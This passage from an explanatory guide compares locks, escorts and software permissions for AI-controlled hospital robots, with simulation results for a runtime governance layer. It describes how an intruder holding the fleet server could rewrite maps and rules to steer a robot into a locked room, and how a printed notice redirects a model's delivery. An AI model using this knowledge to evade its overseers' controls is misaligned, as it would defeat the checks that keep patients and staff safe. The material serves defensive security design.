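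- Authentication establishes who is sending. The hospital's certificate authority signs a certificate for each participant, which must answer a challenge to prove that the certificate is its own.
- Access control determines what each participant may do. A second authority signs a file that lists the topics on which the participant may send or receive, and the messaging system refuses everything else.
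- Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages, or from recording them and playing them back later.

These tools let the hospital apply least privilege, the principle that each program should have only the permissions its job requires. The AI model's program could send a destination but not a wheel speed, and the camera's program could send only pictures. Feng and colleagues recommend least privilege for every node. They would also treat a language model's output as an untrusted suggestion that an independent program must check before anything moves.

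Similar rules can protect information, which escorts are bad at protecting. *SoK* (2025), a review of the cyber security of humanoid robots, describes a program for the TIAGo robot that detected unauthorised commands and listeners, then limited how much video leaked. Another project in the review attached secrecy labels to data so that a program without the right label could not send it out. *ROS2 Connect* (2026) applies an allow-list to robots that people control over the internet. Its server accepts only a login until the user has proved their identity, then forwards only message types listed in advance.

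The precision of the permissions depends on how the hospital groups its programs. SROS2 puts programs into "enclaves", whose members share an identity and a set of permissions. An enclave can cover part of a robot, a whole robot or a whole fleet. Using one enclave for the fleet is the least work, but an intruder who takes over the linen robot then also gets the permissions of the robot that carries controlled drugs.

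SROS2 can also generate the list of permissions by recording every topic a running robot uses. This saves a lot of typing and makes it less likely that a forgotten permission will stop the robot during a task. But if the robot sends diagnostic video to its maker during the recording, the list will allow that too, so someone should review the list and delete any permissions the robot doesn't need.

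Feng and colleagues call topic-level rules necessary but not sufficient, and note that researchers have found vulnerabilities in SROS2 itself, which its maintainers acknowledged and mitigated. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out a more basic limit, which is that the security features protect a message once a program has sent it but don't establish that the message is true. A lost robot standing outside the server room can send a correctly encrypted message, with a valid certificate, reporting that it is outside the pharmacy.

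Many robots may lack these protections. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of ROS users in which 73% thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots from cyber attacks, and only 26% said they had invested anything. The survey is several years old, so practice may have improved, but a hospital should ask its supplier whether the security features are on.

### Roles for a whole fleet

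A hospital with many robots can use role-based access control to avoid writing a separate list of permissions for each one. The hospital gives permissions to a role, such as "sample carrier" or "linen carrier", and assigns each robot a role. A replacement robot then needs only one new entry.

Tusing and Brooks (2023), in *Access Control Requirements for Autonomous Robotic Fleets*, add roles to ROS for fleets of autonomous military vehicles. Each vehicle keeps a local copy of its permissions as a truth table, which someone has worked out in advance. For the hospital, four roles, 15 rooms and the question of whether the robot has a trip assigned to that room would give

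4 × 15 × 2 = 120 answers

The robot only has to look up the right one, so it can decide quickly and without contacting a server.

Tusing and Brooks criticise existing permission systems for ROS for being unable to check whether a policy is consistent and complete. A policy is inconsistent if two rules give different answers to the same request. For example, one rule might admit sample carriers to the pharmacy at all times while another bars every robot during stocktaking. A policy is incomplete if some request has no answer, such as a request to enter a newly opened hospital room. With only 120 answers, a program can check them all before the robot leaves its dock.

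A local copy can be out of date. If the hospital bars robots from the pharmacy at noon and one robot has no radio contact until 12:20, it will follow the old table for 20 minutes. Locking the pharmacy door bars every robot immediately.

### Checks before and during each action

Permission to use a topic is too coarse for a robot with an arm, because the same topic carries the command to lift a tray and the command to pull out a cable. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a separate program, the runtime governance layer, between the AI model and the robot. The model can ask for an action but can't carry it out. Each action goes through seven stages, which for a medicine delivery would look like this:

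1. The model interprets its goal, which is to take a package to Nurse Station 101.
2. It proposes a "capability", a packaged skill such as driving or grasping, with details such as the destination and speed. A description attached to the capability states the permissions it needs, its level of risk, whether the robot can undo it and where it may run.
3. The governance layer checks whether this capability may run here at all, then compares the details with its rules. It can allow the request, deny it, refer it to a person or modify it, for example by lowering the speed.
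4. The action starts, with the limits attached.
5. A program called the watcher compares sensor readings with the limits for as long as the action lasts.
6. If something goes wrong, the layer can pause the robot, stop it, return it to a safe state or call a person.
7. The layer records the request, the decisions and the result, and the model plans its next step.

When the printed notice led a model to deliver to Station 103 instead, the third stage would have blocked the trip, provided that the rule named Station 101. The block doesn't depend on why the model changed the destination.

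Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the robot without passing both checks at the third stage. The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from the governance layer, so it doesn't apply if an intruder can send speed commands straight to the wheels. The hospital would therefore also need SROS2, or something like it, to ensure that only the governance layer can send messages on "cmd_vel".

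They tested the design on a simulated robot arm with a wheeled base. Each trial used one of six capabilities and one of four settings, which ranged from a permissive simulation to a space shared with people. In half the trials, the model requested an unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the other half, the action was permitted at first but could then break a limit, for instance if the robot moved too fast, pressed too hard or entered a forbidden zone, or if a person came too close. A separate experiment tested whether the robot recovered from induced failures, such as a blocked path or a dropped grasp. Each method had 1,000 trials, in five batches of 200.

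| Method | Unauthorised requests intercepted | Violations detected during an action | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Checks built into each capability | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| Filter modelled on AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Two-stage filter modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

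AutoRT and RoboGuard are earlier safety systems for robots controlled by language models. Qin and colleagues had to rebuild them from published descriptions, so the originals might perform differently. They report that RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% in its original evaluation. In their own comparison, the three better methods intercepted the same share of unauthorised requests, which suggests that checking a request beforehand is the easier part.

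In simulation, 17 of 507 unauthorised requests got through, mostly because the capability was legitimate but the setting was wrong. No legitimate request was refused by mistake, but Qin and colleagues expect some would be in real buildings, where the line between permitted and forbidden is less clear.

The figure of 61.3% is less informative than it looks because the researchers set the simulated watcher's probability of detecting each violation in advance. The watcher did not have to recognise anything. The probability was 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the setting, and these average 60%. The researchers acknowledge the circularity. When they raised the probability in steps from 0% to 100%, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. In a real building, a more sensitive watcher would also raise more false alarms, which they did not measure.

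The results for particular violations need the same caution. The watcher detected 50.3% of entries into forbidden zones, the violation most relevant to the server room, and only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The second figure is low mainly because the watcher looked for people only in the shared setting. That setting accounted for a quarter to a third of the tests, so the watcher must have detected at least about three-quarters of the approaches within it. A hospital is always a shared setting, so 24.8% probably understates the detection rate there.

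The simulation does establish that a filter that checks only the request can't respond to anything that happens afterwards. For example, the robot may have permission to drive to the laboratory but enter the server room on the way because its wheels slipped or its map was wrong. This limitation is nearly true by definition, but it is useful to know when a supplier offers such a filter.

Some requests also needed a person's approval. The system blocked every unapproved high-risk request with the approval step and allowed all of them without it. Because the approvals were random, the test shows that the approval step works, but not that a tired supervisor would use it well.

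The checks are very fast. In the simulation they took less than a millionth of a second, and Qin and colleagues expect a real ROS 2 system to add 100 to 500 millionths per message. At 1.5 metres per second, the hospital robot moves

1.5 × 0.0005 = 0.00075 metres

in that time, or less than a millimetre. In the earlier example, an attentive porter's delay let it travel 2.55 metres before the brakes took effect.

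If the governance layer crashes, the robot halts. Halting is the right choice for containment, but Qin and colleagues warn that it could cause harm in urgent work. They also accept that their design doesn't suit models that turn camera images directly into movement, because those models never request a named capability. For such models, the layer would have to limit the arm's speed and reach instead. Nobody has yet tested the framework on a physical robot.

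### An approval that lapses

A permission is only as good as the testing behind it, and the testing applies to a particular robot doing a particular job. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would tie each approval to the system's version, task, body and environment, as well as to who has authority over it and what evidence supports it. The central condition is simple:

(version, task, body, place) now = (version, task, body, place) tested

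If any of the four changes, the approval lapses until someone has worked out whether the change matters.

Software updates are the obvious case, but the other three items matter too. A robot that carries trays safely may not open drawers safely. A longer gripper or a heavier load changes how far the robot can reach and how quickly it can stop. A new wing may have glass doors that the robot's laser scanner doesn't detect.

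Many of these changes don't look like faults. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists retrained models, firmware updates, recalibrated sensors, new tools, network changes and new users, along with incidents and newly discovered hazards. If a technician replaces a robot's camera overnight, the robot keeps its name and badge, and every door still opens for it the next morning, although nobody has tested it with the new camera.

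Testing everything again after each change would take a lot of time. With three tasks, two grippers and five areas, the hospital has 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations. If the maker updates the software every two weeks, that means 26 × 30 = 780 tests a year, or 260 hours at 20 minutes each. The framework therefore calls for an impact analysis. A small change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body or basic behaviour may require a new evaluation. A better average benchmark score isn't a sufficient reason to install an update, because the average can improve while behaviour near the server room gets worse.

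Software can enforce the lapse automatically. Before each trip, a program could compute a fingerprint of the installed software (a short code that changes if any part of the software does) and compare it with the approved one. A badge reader can't do this because it recognises only the badge, but the hospital could set the access control system to activate the badge only after the fingerprint matches. A robot under an intruder's control could report a false fingerprint, so a separate chip should do the checking when the robot starts.

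*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* allows a robot whose approval has lapsed to keep operating under restrictions, such as lower speed, a smaller area or continuous supervision. After an update, a porter could walk with the robot as if it were new until the tests are complete, so it would need an escort only occasionally rather than permanently.

The framework also includes six proposed levels of trustworthiness, T0 to T5. At T1, the robot does narrow, predefined work under independent limits on its position, speed and force, and people supervise it continuously. At T3, it can carry out a whole task in validated conditions, and must ask for help early enough to continue safely. At T4, it can deal with foreseeable failures without an immediate human response. The same robot could be at T3 in the laboratory corridor and T1 in the new wing, and it can drop a level when the evidence for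 its current level expires. The levels have no numerical thresholds yet, so a hospital can use them to work out what to ask about its robot, but not to certify it.

### The two kinds of control side by side

| | Physical access control | Software permissions |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Entry to a room, floor or building | Any action that a program has to request |
| Who enforces it | Walls, locks and escorts | Programs on the robot or a server |
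| Precision | Whole rooms, or single actions if an escort knows the rule | Single objects, speeds, users and times |
| Speed | Immediate for a locked door, seconds for an escort | Usually under a millisecond |
| Cost per robot | Almost nothing for an existing lock, one person's time for an escort | Small, though new versions need testing |
| Record kept | The door, badge and time, or an escort's notes | The request, the rule, the decision and the result |
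| Dependence on the AI's own computers | None for a wall or mechanical lock | High if the checks run on the same computer |
| Effect on network actions | None | Can refuse them |

Software's main advantage is that one change can apply to many robots at once. If an infection breaks out on a ward, a new rule can keep 20 robots away within seconds, whereas someone would have to tell each of 20 escorts. Software is also the only option in the table that affects network actions. Locks made no difference in the network incidents of 2026, but a program that allowed only listed connections might have stopped the models from reaching other organisations.

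Software also keeps better records. After a delivery goes wrong, a door log may show that the robot's badge opened the pharmacy at 14:12. The kind of record Qin and colleagues describe would also show the model's request for Station 103, the rule that applied and what the robot did next. Investigators can also learn from refused requests, because a model that requests entry to the server room ten times in a week has a problem even if it never gets in.

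Physical limits work without anyone having to trust the robot's code or know what it contains. A wall works just as well after the maker replaces the AI model. It can also prevent harm that nobody thought to forbid. The hospital might permit the capability "pick up tray" without realising that the arm swings wide enough to catch a cable. That could be a nuisance in the laboratory, but a locked door keeps the arm away from the server room's cables whatever the robot is doing.

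Design partly determines how much each kind of control depends on the AI's computers. A permission check on the robot's main computer shares that computer's faults, but the hospital can run the check on a separate one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* goes further for force limits and collision protection, recommending that they sit close to the motors and that the AI model be unable to override them. An electronic lock controlled by the fleet server depends on the AI's computers almost as much as a software rule does.

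Physical controls and software permissions are closer in cost than they first appear. Escorts are expensive, as the South Korean companies found, but one lock works for any number of robots and may already be on the door. The cost of software permissions comes mostly from writing good rules and retesting them after changes. A lock is probably cheaper if only one room is off limits.

### A pharmacy cabinet and a locked server room

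Suppose the robot collects medicines from the pharmacy but must never open one cabinet, which holds controlled drugs. The pharmacy door can't enforce this rule, because the robot has to enter the pharmacy to do its job, and it is then in the same room as the cabinet. The cabinet could have its own lock, but pharmacists who open it many times a day may leave it unlocked.

A software rule can apply to a single cabinet, but a rule about topics can't do this, because the topic that moves the arm carries the commands for every cabinet in the room. The hospital needs a check on each action, like the third stage in Qin and colleagues' design, that denies any request to open cabinet 7. This check depends on knowing which cabinet the robot is facing. If the camera misreads a 7 as a 1, the model will send a request to open cabinet 1 and the check will allow it. A second rule that keeps the arm at least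 30 centimetres from cabinet 7's position on the map would still work if the label were misread, but not if the position were badly wrong.

A porter escorting the robot can also enforce the rule if the pharmacist has given them a note about cabinet 7. The porter can read the cabinet number without relying on the robot's camera, but has to be looking at the right moment.

Suppose the cabinet is safe, but an intruder controls the fleet server and wants the robot to enter the locked server room. The intruder redraws the map to show the room as a corridor, adds it to the list of permitted destinations and assigns a delivery there. If the governance layer runs on the same server, the intruder can rewrite its rules too, and the trip will pass every check.

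Checks on the robot itself would withstand an intruder for longer. SROS2 uses signed permission files, so the robot can reject a file that lacks a valid signature. That protection fails if the signing keys are on the fleet server. The SROS2 tools create the keys for both authorities in one folder, and the hospital should move the keys to an offline machine as soon as it has signed its files. Even then, the intruder can give any order the existing permissions allow.

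A mechanical lock on the server room doesn't depend on software permissions, so it keeps the robot out even when an intruder controls it. The robot stays in the corridor until somebody notices it. The intruder can still use it to block a ward or photograph the screens at a nurses' desk, because the lock protects only one room. In this case the lock protects the server room better than software does, whereas in the pharmacy a door was no use.

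### Whether two safeguards multiply

People often defend layers of protection with a simple multiplication. If a software rule and a locked door each fail 5% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail together

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of the time. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a hospital robot.

As with the two operators who relied on the same message, the multiplication goes wrong when one event can defeat both safeguards. Let q be the rate at which each one fails, and β the share of those failures that have a common cause. The chance that both fail is then roughly

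P = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If a fifth of the failures share a cause,

P = 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0100 + 0.0016 = 0.0116

or 1.16%, more than four times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared part.

At the rate assumed earlier of one wrong turn per thousand trips, a robot making forty trips a day would take about 15 wrong turns a year. If all of them led towards the server room, the robot would get in about once in 27 years with independent safeguards and about once in six years with the shared cause.

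Adding a third safeguard may help much less than people expect. If it has the same failure rate and the same shared cause as the first two, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)³, or about 1.01%, compared with 1.16% for two. If the hospital keeps two safeguards and halves the shared fraction to a tenth, the chance that both fail drops to 0.70%. Separating the existing safeguards is therefore more useful than adding another that depends on the same equipment.

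In a hospital, door controls and robot permissions are most likely to fail together because one server runs both the badges and the robots. Separate servers can still share a power supply or a network. Someone may also have copied a list of forbidden rooms containing a wrong room number from one system to the other. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes a similar problem with sensors, which may look independent but share a clock, a processor or a calibration procedure.

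Human behavior can also make an escort's reliability depend on the software, even when the two share no equipment. Research on automation complacency suggests that a porter acting as escort may watch less carefully if they know the software catches most errors.

Average failure rates are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an intruder will look for a shared cause of failure and exploit it. Once someone controls a server that runs both safeguards, the chance that both fail is close to 100%, however rarely ordinary faults disable them.

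The hospital can look for shared causes of failure by disconnecting the fleet server on a quiet Sunday, with a porter beside each robot. The server room should stay locked, its door sensor should still alert the security desk, and the porters' stop buttons should still work. Anything that fails when the server is disconnected depended on it. This test doesn't show what an intruder could do while the server is running, so the hospital should also give a tester the administrator's password and ask them to get a robot through the server room door.
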